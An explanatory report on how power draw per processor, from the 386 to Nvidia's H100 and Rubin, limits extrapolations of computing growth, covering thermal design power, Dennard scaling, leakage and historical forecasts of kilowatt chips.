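# Power per chip as a limit on extrapolating computing trends

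## What power per chip measures and how it enters a forecast of computing

Power per chip is the manufacturer's rated power draw for one packaged processor, in watts. For leading processors, it has risen from a watt or two in the mid-1980s to more than a kilowatt in 2026. Forecasts of computing have usually tracked the number of transistors on a chip, which has grown roughly exponentially for some sixty years. But transistors need energy to operate, so a forecast that counts only transistors ignores the possibility that power requirements could stop computing from growing even if the transistor count keeps rising.

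In the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a US expert committee reasoned that if the energy per function falls more slowly than the number of functions per second rises, power must rise, and with it the cost of supplying electricity and removing heat. The committee concluded that power had already become the limiting constraint on the performance of a single processor. Whether power also limits computing as a whole depends a good deal on what one counts.

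### From transistors to watts

A transistor is a microscopic switch that passes or blocks current depending on the voltage on its control terminal. Manufacturers make billions of them at once on a single piece of silicon, called a die, then seal one or more dies into a finished product, called a chip. Nvidia's H100, for example, is an accelerator, a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The hardware database TechPowerUp lists it with one die of 814 square millimetres, 80 billion transistors and a maximum power draw of 700 watts.

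A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. An H100 running at its rated 700 watts therefore takes in 700 joules every second. Practically all of that energy leaves the chip as heat, so engineers use the same wattage for the electricity supplied and the heat that the cooling must remove.

The standard formula for where the watts go, as Atienza, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management*, give it, has two main parts, switching and leakage:

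chip power = (activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency) + (leakage current × voltage)

Capacitance measures how much electric charge the transistors and their wires need for a given change in voltage. It grows with the number of transistors and the length of the wiring. Each time a circuit switches on, the supply delivers a charge equal to capacitance times voltage. The energy supplied is that charge times the voltage, so it is proportional to the voltage squared. Frequency is the number of clock ticks per second, and activity is the average share of the circuitry that switches during a tick. Leakage is the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. It rises with temperature and became a serious obstacle in the early 2000s.

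By this formula, a chip can have more transistors without using more power. Doubling the number of transistors doubles the capacitance if nothing else changes, but smaller transistors each have less capacitance and can work at a lower voltage. Under Dennard scaling, these savings exactly offset the increase in the number of transistors on a die of fixed size.

A faster clock also generally needs a higher voltage, so over the normal working range switching power grows roughly with the cube of the frequency. If a designer cuts both voltage and frequency by 10 percent, switching power falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of its original value. The chip loses only 10 percent of its speed, so it does more work per joule.

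The activity term is easy to overlook because it depends on the program and even on the data. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) found that the power draw of the same kind of chip differed by up to 100 watts depending on whether they filled the arrays with random numbers, which flip more transistors, or constant ones. The researchers also capped the H100's power at levels from 200 to 700 watts. Multiplying large matrices used all the power the cap allowed, but a program that mostly moved data to and from memory needed only about 350 watts to reach full speed.

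### Rated power and actual draw

The usual published measure of power per chip is thermal design power (TDP), the heat output that a chip's cooling must be built to handle. TDP is a specification for designers of coolers and power supplies, and manufacturers have some freedom in setting it. It can also differ between versions of the same chip. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists "up to 700W (configurable)" for the version that mounts directly on a server board and 300 to 350 watts for the version on a plug-in card. The card's rated arithmetic speed is 76 percent of the board version's, at half the power or less, though its memory is also slower.

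Definitions of TDP also differ between makers, and even within one company. On a product page, Intel defines TDP as the average power a processor uses at its base frequency under a demanding workload of Intel's choosing. On a support page, Intel describes it as consumption under the maximum theoretical load, and says it has used the term Processor Base Power instead since its twelfth-generation processors. A chip may exceed its base power for short periods, according to an Intel datasheet (2026). A series of TDPs spanning several decades therefore mixes sustained averages with ceilings. This hardly matters for a rise of several hundredfold, but it matters a lot when interpreting a change of 10 percent.

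The H100's power rating is close to the most the chip will draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado drew a mean peak of 696 watts per chip in a stress test and 72.5 watts when idle. Ordinary workloads draw an amount between these two figures.

The gap is wider for a whole server, or node. A node with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, of which the H100s account for 5.6 and the other processors, memory, networking and fans for the rest. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such node at Brookhaven National Laboratory never drew more than 8.48 kilowatts, even in a test meant to load everything at once. Training a language model drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts.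 Training an image classifier drew 4.68 kilowatts when the node processed 512 images at a time and 6.26 when it processed 4,096. Although the larger batches drew more power, training with them took a fifth of the time and used a quarter of the energy.

Many estimates of AI's energy use multiply rated power by hours of operation. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined the Brookhaven data with published measurements from larger systems and found that heavy training averaged no more than 76 percent of the node's rated power. Estimates based on thermal design power (TDP) missed the measured power by 27 to 37 percent. Mytton suggests 75 percent of TDP as a rule of thumb in *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, but warns that the spread around it is wide.

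The rating still matters because builders plan for it. Brookhaven sized its racks for five such nodes at their rated power, plus a margin. Five nodes at 10.2 kilowatts need 51 kilowatts, which would also supply six nodes at the highest draw that Latif and colleagues measured. Planning by TDP therefore meant that each rack held five servers instead of six.

### What counts as one chip

Power per chip depends on what counts as a chip, and Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs twice. Its Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H100, put two dies in one package, as do the Rubin accelerators that follow them. In March 2025 Nvidia said it would start counting dies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap*, and a rack with 72 Rubin packages became the "NVL144". By January 2026 it had gone back to counting packages, and the same rack was again called the "NVL72",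 according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). If Nvidia had kept counting dies, the stated power per "GPU" would have halved without any change in the silicon.

Counting packages, as this report does, makes the historical rise in power per chip look steeper than counting dies would. Both counts are valid, but for questions of cooling the better measure is often power density, the watts per square centimetre of die. The H100's 700 watts over 8.14 square centimetres of die come to 86 watts per square centimetre. The die's own figure is somewhat lower, because the 700 watts also power memory beside it in the package. Ujeniya and colleagues found that this memory used 100 to 110 watts during heavy arithmetic.

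### The three factors of total computing

Power enters a forecast through an identity:

total operations per second = number of chips × watts per chip × operations per joule

Operations per second equal the number of chips times the watts per chip times the operations per joule. This holds by definition, because a watt is a joule per second. The only conditions are that the watts are those the chips draw while doing the counted operations, and that the operations are all of one kind. The second condition is easy to violate by mixing precisions. Nvidia's datasheet lists exactly twice as many operations per second for the H100 on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at the same 700 watts, so a change of precision can be mistaken for an improvement in hardware.

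A hypothetical example shows what a ceiling on power per chip does and does not limit. A company starts with 1,000 chips, each drawing 500 watts and doing 100 billion operations per joule.

| Case | Chips | Watts per chip | Operations per joule | Power for all chips | Total operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 500 | 100 billion | 500 kW | 50 quadrillion |
| Watts per chip frozen | 3,000 | 500 | 200 billion | 1,500 kW | 300 quadrillion |
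| Total power frozen, same size of chip | 1,000 | 500 | 200 billion | 500 kW | 100 quadrillion |
| Total power frozen, larger chips | 500 | 1,000 | 200 billion | 500 kW | 100 quadrillion |

If watts per chip stay constant, total computing still grows sixfold, because the company buys more chips and they perform more operations per joule. If total power stays constant, computing only doubles. The power of each chip then makes no difference, so 500 large chips do as much computing as 1,000 small ones. A ceiling on watts per chip would stop the growth of computing only if the number of chips and the operations per joule also stopped growing.

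The actual record looks more like the second row than the third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a factor of 1.6 from more chips and another 1.6 from more performance per chip. Performance per chip is watts per chip times operations per joule. The research group Epoch AI found that power per GPU had grown by only a few percent a year in the hardware used for notable training runs since 2011. Power has grown faster in leading chips, but even if it grew 15 percent a year, operations per joule would have to grow about 1.4-fold a year for performance per chip to grow 1.6-fold.

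The factors are not independent, however, so forecasting each one alone would be a mistake. Voltage affects both watts per chip and operations per joule, as the example of the 10 percent cut shows. Ujeniya and colleagues saw this in their matrix test, where each extra 100 watts between 500 and 700 watts increased speed by only about 10 percent. Running more chips at lower power therefore yields more operations per joule, but it requires buying more chips.

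Doubling the chips also does not always double the useful work. When Vercellino and colleagues spread the fine-tuning of a language model over 16 nodes instead of two, the job ran only 2.9 times as fast on eight times as many nodes, and it used more energy in total. Part of the shortfall came from their settings, since they kept the standard benchmark configuration instead of retuning the training for the larger system. But the identity also counts operations used for coordination and repetition.

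### Heat, current and supply

People who say that computing will "run out of power" may mean any of three limits, and each calls for different engineering.

Heat limits how much power a die can use. The silicon must stay below a maximum temperature, and how many watts it can give off at that temperature depends on its area and on the cooling. Chips slow down to stay within their power and temperature limits. *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019) found two separate slowdown mechanisms in a small Nvidia accelerator. The chip lowered its clock whenever it reached its power limit, and at 85 degrees Celsius it lowered the clock again, much more sharply. Even below 85 degrees, the power limit forced the clock lower as the chip grew warmer. Better cooling would therefore have eased both slowdowns, though it would not have raised the power limit itself.

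Current limits how much power can be delivered to the die. Power is voltage times current, and modern chips run at very low voltage, about 0.6 to 0.8 volts according to Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi (2026), in *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*. Feeding 700 watts to a die at 0.7 volts takes 1,000 amperes. The wiring wastes power in proportion to the square of the current. Krishnakumar and Partin-Vaisband (2023), in *Vertical Power Delivery for Emerging Packaging and Integration Platforms*, calculated that with a resistance of a few thousandths of an ohm between the voltage converter and the die, 1,000 amperes would lose more than 4 kilowatts on the way, several times what the chip uses. Lowering the voltage is the best way to save energy per operation, but if designers use the savings to add transistors and keep the wattage the same, the current rises. Zahner and colleagues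 cite projections of 2,000 amperes or more by 2028.

The power supply limits the whole site, which uses electricity for more than chips. Engineers express part of this extra demand as power usage effectiveness, the electricity used by the whole facility divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. The processors, memory and networks around the accelerators also add to the total. To estimate the power that all AI chips sold through 2025 would need, Epoch AI multiplied their TDP by 2.5 to cover everything else and arrived at about 30 gigawatts. As Epoch AI notes, this is what the chips would require if they all ran at full power at once, so it is closer to a planning figure than a consumption figure.

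Heat and current limit the watts per chip. Electricity supply limits the number of chips times the watts per chip, and when supply is the binding limit, only more operations per joule can raise total computing. Nvidia has begun to sell its products on that basis. *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that at a conference in August 2026, the company said its power management would let an operator install 40,000 Rubin GPUs at a site with a fixed 100 megawatts, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. A month earlier, Nvidia had advertised the Rubin rack as producing about ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt as the previous rack (Hsiao, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026).

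## 1965 to 2000: why chips drew more power as transistors shrank

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, published the extrapolation now known as Moore's law. The same article raised the concern that more transistors would mean more heat. Moore tracked the number of components per circuit that made each component cheapest. That number was about 50 and had roughly doubled every year, and he extended the trend to predict 65,000 components by 1975. His trend line had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

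In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore asked whether the heat from tens of thousands of components on one piece of silicon could be removed. He granted that a standard high-speed computer packed into the volume of its components alone would glow brightly at the power levels of the day. He gave no figures, but he expected integrated circuits to avoid this problem because they are flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface that can release it. Most of their power also goes into charging wires and other capacitance, and a function that occupies a small area has little capacitance to charge. He added that shrinking a circuit lets it run "at higher speed for the same power per unit area".

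That last remark was right in principle, but it concerns power density. A die twice as large at the same density still draws twice the power. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts that when Moore reviewed the first ten years of his trend in 1975, he found that larger dies had contributed nearly as much to the growth in component count as smaller components had. Enlarging the die to fit more components adds heat, while shrinking the components can make room for more without extra heat. In the same review, Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

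### Dennard scaling

Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rule behind Moore's remark, as their department manager recounts in *MOSFET Scaling* (Critchlow, 1999). In 1970 IBM wanted a semiconductor memory about a thousand times cheaper than its existing main memory, which called for transistors a fifth of the usual size. The group took a transistor it understood well, with a working length of 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and a supply of up to 20 volts, and reduced its dimensions and voltage together rather than designing a new one from scratch. If the voltage falls in step with the distances, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the smaller device should be as reliable as the larger one. Shrinking the transistor fivefold therefore meant lowering the maximum supply voltage from 20 volts to 4.

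Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen derived the theory within days. When Dennard presented it in 1972, some of the audience laughed at the insulating layer he called for, which was a fifth as thick as many engineers thought practical. The full paper followed in 1974.

Chip makers usually shrink lengths to about 0.7 of their former value, because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49 and a circuit then fits into half the area. Each such step is a process generation, labelled by a feature size in microns. Shekhar Borkar, who directed circuit research at Intel, worked through one step in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999). Suppose a manufacturer takes an existing processor and makes the same design at 0.7 of the size:

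- Capacitance is proportional to the area of the charged surfaces divided by the thickness of the insulator between them. It becomes 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7.
- Voltage becomes 0.7, to keep the field constant.
- Each switching step takes 0.7 of the time, so frequency becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

These changes multiply switching power by 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49. The processor runs 43 percent faster on half the power and in half the area, so its power density stays the same. The manufacturer can put a second copy in the freed half of the die and get twice the transistors at the original power.

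If the manufacturer keeps the voltage the same, the processor's relative power is 0.7 × 1² × (1/0.7) = 1. The processor draws as much power as before in half the area, so a die of the original size, filled with the smaller transistors, draws twice as much.

| After one shrink to 0.7 | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance of the circuit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
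| Energy per switching event | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Power of the circuit | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area of the circuit | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power density | 1 | about 2 |
| Power of a full die of the original size | 1 | about 2 |

Both columns leave out leakage, which was still small. The right-hand column also shows less power than theory predicts. Critchlow points out that a stronger field makes transistors switch even faster, so in the ideal case frequency would roughly double and the power of each circuit would rise. In practice, electrons in a strong field approach a top speed, so much of that extra gain never appeared.

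### Fifteen years at five volts

For most of the first two decades after Dennard's derivation, the industry shrank transistors while keeping the voltage constant. Critchlow dates this period from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. Manufacturers stayed at 5 volts because new chips had to work on the same circuit boards as the most popular family of logic chips, which ran at that voltage. Early chips of the type Dennard studied had used 10 to 20 volts, so the move to 5 volts left the electric fields in many transistors weaker than they needed to be. Engineers could therefore shrink the transistors several times before the fields became dangerously strong.

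By the mid-1980s engineers were seriously discussing a move to 3.3 volts to save power. Systems and marketing staff resisted because their companies had invested heavily in 5-volt parts and mixing the two voltages on one board was awkward. Another reason to wait was that chips built for a higher voltage vary less when manufactured. At a given performance, a transistor built for a higher voltage is longer, so the same error in its length affects its speed less.

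Critchlow credits the move to CMOS circuits with extending the life of the 5-volt supply by several years. Earlier chips drew current steadily even when nothing was switching. CMOS, which Intel and others adopted widely in the 1980s, pairs complementary transistors so that one of each pair is off and significant current flows only when the pair switches. In his presentation *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, Holt (2005), the head of Intel's manufacturing group, described CMOS as one of a series of such changes, roughly one per decade, that each made silicon more power-efficient.

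None of these changes stopped the rise for long. Large computers had used bipolar transistors, which were faster and hotter, before switching to CMOS. Electronics Cooling's *The history of power dissipation* (2000) reproduces a comparison in which the power of CMOS chips rose along the same curve as that of bipolar chips, about ten years later. A record that begins in 1985 starts so low because the switch to CMOS had just lowered power per chip.

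Around 1990, power and reliability together forced the voltage down. According to Borkar, Intel held voltage constant until the 0.8-micron generation. Voltage then fell more slowly than feature size, rather than in step with it as Borkar reports. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found in *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, that manufacturers went to 3.3 volts in the 0.6-micron generation, and that voltage then fell only with about the square root of feature size until 0.13 microns. At that rate, shrinking features to 0.7 of their previous size lowers the voltage to 0.84 of its previous value. The power of the circuit becomes 0.7 × 0.7 × (1/0.7) = 0.7 in half the area, so power density rises by about 43 percent per generation. Designers accepted this because the higher voltage gave them faster circuits and more protection against electrical noise.

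The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) makes the common argument that without Dennard scaling, added transistors would eventually have melted the chip. That must be true over enough generations, but transistor counts grew exponentially for some fifteen years while the industry did not lower voltage as Dennard scaling requires, and for another decade while it lowered voltage less than required. This was possible because early chips drew so little power that it could rise a great deal before heat became a limit.

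### Faster clocks and larger dies

Even a full reduction in voltage would not have kept power per chip constant, because manufacturers did more than shrink old designs. Borkar compared several generations of Intel processors with the theory and found two large differences.

Clock frequency doubled with each generation, although theory predicted an increase of only 43 percent. Borkar found that average transistor size fell by about 30 percent per generation, as expected, so oversized transistors did not explain the extra speed. Part of it came from better circuits and the rest from pipelining, in which designers split the processing of an instruction into more, shorter stages. A signal then passes through fewer gates (small groups of transistors that compute one logical step) in each clock cycle. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that if frequency had risen only with gate speed, processors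 would have been running at about 500 megahertz at the time of their paper, several times slower than real processors ran.

Dies also grew by about 25 percent per generation. Manufacturers used this area for still more circuitry, and every added square millimetre needed power.

One departure went the other way. The capacitance that switches in each square millimetre should have risen by 43 percent per generation, but it rose by only 30 to 35 percent, because new designs packed their transistors less tightly than theory allowed. Taking Borkar's 25 percent as growth in area, the effects combine like this for a new leading processor, even with the voltage falling by the full 30 percent:

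1.3 (capacitance per area) × 1.25 (area) × 0.49 (voltage²) × 2 (frequency) ≈ 1.6

If the die had not grown and the clock had risen by only 43 percent, the same product would have been about 0.9, so shrinking alone would have reduced power slightly. On these figures, the whole increase came from choices designers made to gain performance.

Data on ordinary logic chips show a similar pattern over a shorter period. According to figures that Electronics Cooling took from a Lucent data book, power per gate per megahertz fell from 0.64 to 0.15 microwatts between 1995 and 1999, while the number of gates per device rose from 300,000 to 3 million. The tenfold increase in gates outweighed the fourfold drop in power per gate, so each device's power per megahertz more than doubled, even without counting any increase in clock speed.

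The magazine then multiplied 0.15 microwatts by 5 million gates and 500 megahertz, and got 375 watts. No desktop processor of the time came near that. The calculation assumes that every gate is active at every clock tick, but most gates in a real processor are idle at any moment. Designers deliberately kept more of them idle. In the processor that Tiwari, Singh and colleagues analysed at Intel in *Reducing Power in High-performance Microprocessors* (1998), the clock network used more power than any other part. The engineers saved much of that power by cutting off the clock to any block with no work to do, a technique called clock gating.

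Danowitz and colleagues estimated the effect of such savings over a longer period. From the 386 to a Pentium 4, feature size shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and frequency rose 200-fold. Those changes imply a 200-fold rise in power density (16 × 200 / 4²), but the actual rise up to 2005 was a little more than 32-fold.

### From the 386 to the Pentium III

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, used half a watt, and the 386 of 1985 used a watt or two. The table covers Intel's leading desktop processors after the 386.

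| Processor | Process (microns) | Voltage | Clock (MHz) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486 | 1.0 | 5 | | 4 |
| Pentium | 0.8 | 5 | 66 | 16 |
| Pentium | 0.5 | 3.3 | 100 | 10 |
| Pentium | 0.35 | 3.3 | 200 | 17 |
| Pentium III | 0.25 | 2.05 | 600 | 34.5 |
| Pentium III | 0.18 | 1.75 | 600 | 19.5 |

The three Pentium rows show a power saving that quickly disappeared. The drop from 5 to 3.3 volts multiplied switching power by 0.44, and the faster clock multiplied it by 1.5. Together these reduce 16 watts to about 10. Intel then doubled the clock at the same voltage, and power returned to its original level even though the transistors had shrunk further. Tiwari and colleagues used this case to argue that lower voltage alone would not solve the problem.

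Intel's specifications for the Pentium III allow a rare comparison of two versions of a chip at the same clock speed. At 600 megahertz, the 0.25-micron version has a TDP of 34.5 watts and the 0.18-micron version has a TDP of 19.5 watts. The formula predicts about 18 watts for the newer version, based on its lower voltage and smaller features. The two versions also have different cache memory, so the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that power scaled much as Dennard had described. Power per chip rose because Intel usually increased the clock speed as well.

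Intel engineers reported in *Managing the Impact of Increasing Microprocessor Power Consumption* (Gunther, Binns and colleagues, 2001) that the maximum power of Intel processors had slightly more than doubled every four years over a fifteen-year period. Power therefore grew by about 19 percent a year, or at least thirteenfold over the whole period. This roughly matches Borkar's factor of 1.6 per generation, which implies growth of 1.9 to 2.6 times in four years if a generation lasts two to three years. The match is only rough because real voltages fell more slowly than Borkar's calculation assumes.

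Transistor counts grew much faster than power. Danowitz and colleagues found a 16,000-fold increase in the 25 years after the 386, or a doubling about every 1.8 years. In the four years that power took to double, the transistor count grew more than fourfold, so the power per transistor fell by more than half. A 1985 extrapolation based only on transistor counts would have held for the rest of the century, even though power per chip was also growing exponentially, more slowly and from a very low starting point.

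Press reports of the time give a steeper rise, but they are a poor basis for a trend. Fixmer (2002), in *Internet Insight*, an article for the trade magazine eWeek, reported that Intel's top processors went from 1 watt for a 20-megahertz 386 to 75 watts for an 800-megahertz Pentium III. The 75-watt figure does not fit Intel's data. If the 0.18-micron chip draws 19.5 watts at 600 megahertz, it should draw about 26 watts at 800, and no plausible increase in voltage would triple that. Fixmer does not explain the figure, which may include other parts of a server.

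The figure for the 386 is more accurate but probably too low. *Intel Redesigns 386 For Embedded Market*, a 1993 trade report, lists a later embedded version with smaller transistors as drawing 1.4 watts at 25 megahertz and 5 volts. That version would draw about 1.1 watts at 20 megahertz, and the original chip presumably drew more.

Extrapolations of power per chip depend on which figures they start from. A rise from 1 watt to 75 between 1985 and 2002 is about 29 percent a year, and at that rate power grows nearly 13-fold in a decade. At Intel's 19 percent, it grows less than sixfold. Makers' specifications and measurements therefore deserve more weight than press figures, even though makers have changed their definitions.

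### What a desktop buyer would pay to cool

By the late 1990s, the heat from chips was concentrated enough to look alarming. Borkar calculated that chips of the 0.6-micron generation had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate. The price of the computer limited how much heat a desktop processor could give off. Engineers already knew how to remove far more heat than these processors produced. Mainframes had used elaborate cooling for decades, and Fixmer put Intel's Itanium, a server processor, at 100 watts.

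Gunther and colleagues plotted the cost of cooling a processor against its heat output, from 20 to 80 watts. A plain block of extruded aluminium was enough at the low end. Hotter processors needed heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cool end. The cost rose faster than the wattage, toward $40. They concluded that designers had to keep maximum power within an envelope "defined by the cost structure of the platform". Blowing more air through the case was an alternative, but rules on fan noise limited it.

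Delivering power added to the cost of a chip, as cooling did. A processor that draws more power at a lower voltage needs much more current, and the wiring and components that deliver it steadily cost money. Tiwari and colleagues counted both cooling and power delivery, and found that once a processor reached 35 to 40 watts, each additional watt added more than a dollar to the cost of every chip. For a company that sells tens of millions of computers, 10 extra watts in each of 10 million machines would cost more than $100 million.

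Retail prices were of the same order of magnitude. Corcoran (2001) reported that a simple heat sink could add $16 to the cost of a $600 chip, and a more elaborate one about twice that. Computer makers also disliked giving up space inside the case for heat sinks.

This kind of cost limit rises when buyers will pay more. The 35-watt threshold at which Intel's engineers began counting added costs in 1998 reflected the price of a desktop computer and the cooling parts then on sale. A forecaster could learn little from it about how much heat a square centimetre of silicon could give off, or what the owner of a much more expensive machine would accept.

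Intel also found a way to get more performance from the same cooling. Gunther and colleagues noted that a program written to produce as much heat as possible drew about 20 percent more power than the most demanding part of a real application, and computer makers had to pay for cooling that could handle the artificial case. For the Pentium 4, Intel placed a temperature sensor at the hottest spot on the die. When the silicon reached its temperature limit, the processor stopped the clock to most of its circuits for a few microseconds at a time until it cooled. Together with more than 400 smaller power savings, this reduced the heat that the cooling had to handle by 40 percent, with no loss of speed that users would notice. A desktop processor's TDP could now be lower than the chip's maximum power.

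## 1999 to 2006: forecasts of kilowatt chips and the end of rising clock speeds

In 1999 Borkar extended the trends in Intel's processors to 2010 and projected a chip that would draw about 2,000 watts, up from 100 watts at the time. He assumed that in each generation the clock speed would keep doubling, the voltage would fall by 30 percent, the die would grow by 25 percent, and capacitance per area would rise as before. If the voltage stopped falling, power would reach roughly 10,000 watts. The supply current would grow from 100 amperes to about 3,000. These estimates covered only switching power and excluded leakage.

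The starting point was high for a desktop processor, since Intel's 600-megahertz Pentium III had a TDP of 34.5 watts. The twentyfold rise in eleven years was also steep, at about 31 percent a year, compared with the 19 percent a year that Gunther and colleagues found for Intel's processors up to 2001. The projected power depends on whether "25 percent" refers to the growth of the die's area or its edge. If the area grows by 25 percent, power rises about 1.6-fold per generation and reaches at most about 1,300 watts by 2010. If the edge grows by 25 percent, the area grows by 56 percent and power doubles with each generation, reaching 2,000 watts by 2010 with generations of about two and a half years.

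The figure of 10,000 watts probably assumes that voltage falls slowly rather than staying fixed. Compared with cutting the voltage by 30 percent each generation, keeping it fixed doubles the power every generation. Over four generations, the power would differ by a factor of 16 or more, not five.

Borkar did not expect anyone to build such a chip, and he proposed limiting the size of the die. A die about 15 millimetres on a side would draw about 100 watts and 300 amperes, and one of 22 millimetres would draw about 200 watts and 500 amperes. He considered both realistic.

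### Gelsinger's forecast for 2010

In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then in charge of processor architecture at Intel, presented the same problem to a large conference of chip designers in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger 2001). He assumed that transistor counts and clock frequency would double every two years, that dies would grow by 14 percent in the same time, and that voltage would fall only a little. He plotted the resulting power through 2008 and called it "prohibitively large for any practical application". Yet the paper, which gives no wattage for the microprocessor of 2010, ends with a forecast that it would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 gigahertz and perform more than a trillion operations per second.

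Between the warning and the forecast, Gelsinger listed ways to get more performance from the same power. Designers could add circuits specialised for one kind of task, put several processors on one die, or enlarge the on-die memory, which uses about a tenth as much power as logic. They could also let one processor switch between two streams of instructions, working on one while the other waits for data. He estimated that this last change would add less than 10 percent to maximum power and more than 30 percent to throughput.

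These remedies increase the work done in each clock tick, but none makes a 20-gigahertz clock practical. Gelsinger had already allowed for some slowing. The Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz when it appeared in late 2000, and doubling that every two years gives 48 gigahertz by 2010. He also had a reason to distrust cautious forecasts. In 1989 Intel had forecast that the processor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at more than 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors, close to the forecast, but its clock ran at six times 250 megahertz.

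The talk is better known than the paper because it compared chips with nuclear reactors. According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, Gelsinger told the audience that nobody wants to take a nuclear reactor onto a plane in a laptop, and doubted that anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip. The Register also reported that chips would be as hot as the surface of the sun by 2015. The underlying comparison is of power density, not temperature. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) reproduces a chart that Fred Pollack, another Intel research director, had shown in 1999, which marks a hot plate, a reactor, a rocket nozzle and the sun's surface on a scale of watts per unit of area. Silicon at 100 degrees Celsius can give off as much heat per square centimetre as something far hotter if the coolant carries the heat away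 fast enough.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Borkar's lower figure of 2,000 watts required the voltage to keep falling by 30 percent per generation. By 2003 it was clear that this would not happen.

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. Suppose the supply is 1.2 volts and the threshold is 0.4 volts. If a manufacturer lowers the supply to 0.8 volts without changing the threshold, the difference halves from 0.8 to 0.4 volts and the transistor becomes much slower. To maintain the speed, the manufacturer must lower the threshold as well.

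A transistor with a lower threshold voltage leaks more when it is off. An energy barrier holds back the electrons in a switched-off transistor, and a lower threshold means a lower barrier. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, and the most energetic few get over the barrier. Their number rises exponentially as the barrier drops. Borkar assumed that at 30 degrees Celsius leakage rises tenfold for every 80 millivolts cut from the threshold, and at 100 degrees for every 100 millivolts. Chip makers can shrink almost everything else about a transistor, but the spread of energies depends on temperature, which doesn't fall as transistors shrink. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues point out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that Dennard had already noted this exception in his 1974 paper.

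Borkar estimated the effect per generation as follows:

- The threshold falls by 15 percent. From 450 millivolts in the 0.25-micron generation, the first step is 68 millivolts, which on a hot chip raises the leakage of each micron of transistor width about fivefold.
- The total width of all the transistors on the die grows by half, so the leakage current grows 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 times.
- The supply voltage falls to 0.7 of its former value, so the leakage power grows 7.5 × 0.7, or about five times.

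Switching power stays constant under Dennard scaling. A chip with 100 watts of switching power and 1 watt of leakage would therefore still have 100 watts of switching power three generations later, but its leakage would have grown to 125 watts.

This explains why voltage reductions worked well for years and then stopped working. The table shows one such reduction on two hypothetical chips that each draw 100 watts. The designer lowers the supply voltage from 1.2 volts to 1.02 and the threshold voltage from 0.3 volts to 0.255, both by 15 percent. Switching power falls by 28 percent. If leakage current rises tenfold for each 100-millivolt drop in threshold, it grows 2.8-fold, and leakage power grows 2.4-fold.

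| | Chip with little leakage | Chip with much leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Switching power before | 99 W | 77 W |
| Leakage power before | 1 W | 23 W |
| Switching power after | 72 W | 56 W |
| Leakage power after | 2 W | 55 W |
| Total after | 74 W | 111 W |

The same step saves a quarter of the power on the first chip and adds a tenth on the second.

A designer who wants the least total power at a given speed should therefore lower the threshold only up to a point. Horowitz and colleagues put that point where leakage is about 30 percent of switching power, but the optimum is broad, and any ratio between 20 and 100 percent raises energy use by less than 10 percent. They concluded that much of the rise in leakage around 2000 was deliberate, because designers accepted it to reduce total power. Once leakage reached its optimal share, lowering the threshold further no longer helped, so a lower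 supply voltage meant a slower chip. Horowitz and colleagues date this change to the 130-nanometre generation, and one generation earlier for high-performance processors.

Borkar reached a similar conclusion in *Getting Gigascale Chips* (ACM Queue, October 2003). He wrote that leakage was approaching half of total power, and that lowering the voltage further made no sense beyond that share. At the time, a Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 gigahertz and 1.4 volts and drew about 75 watts.

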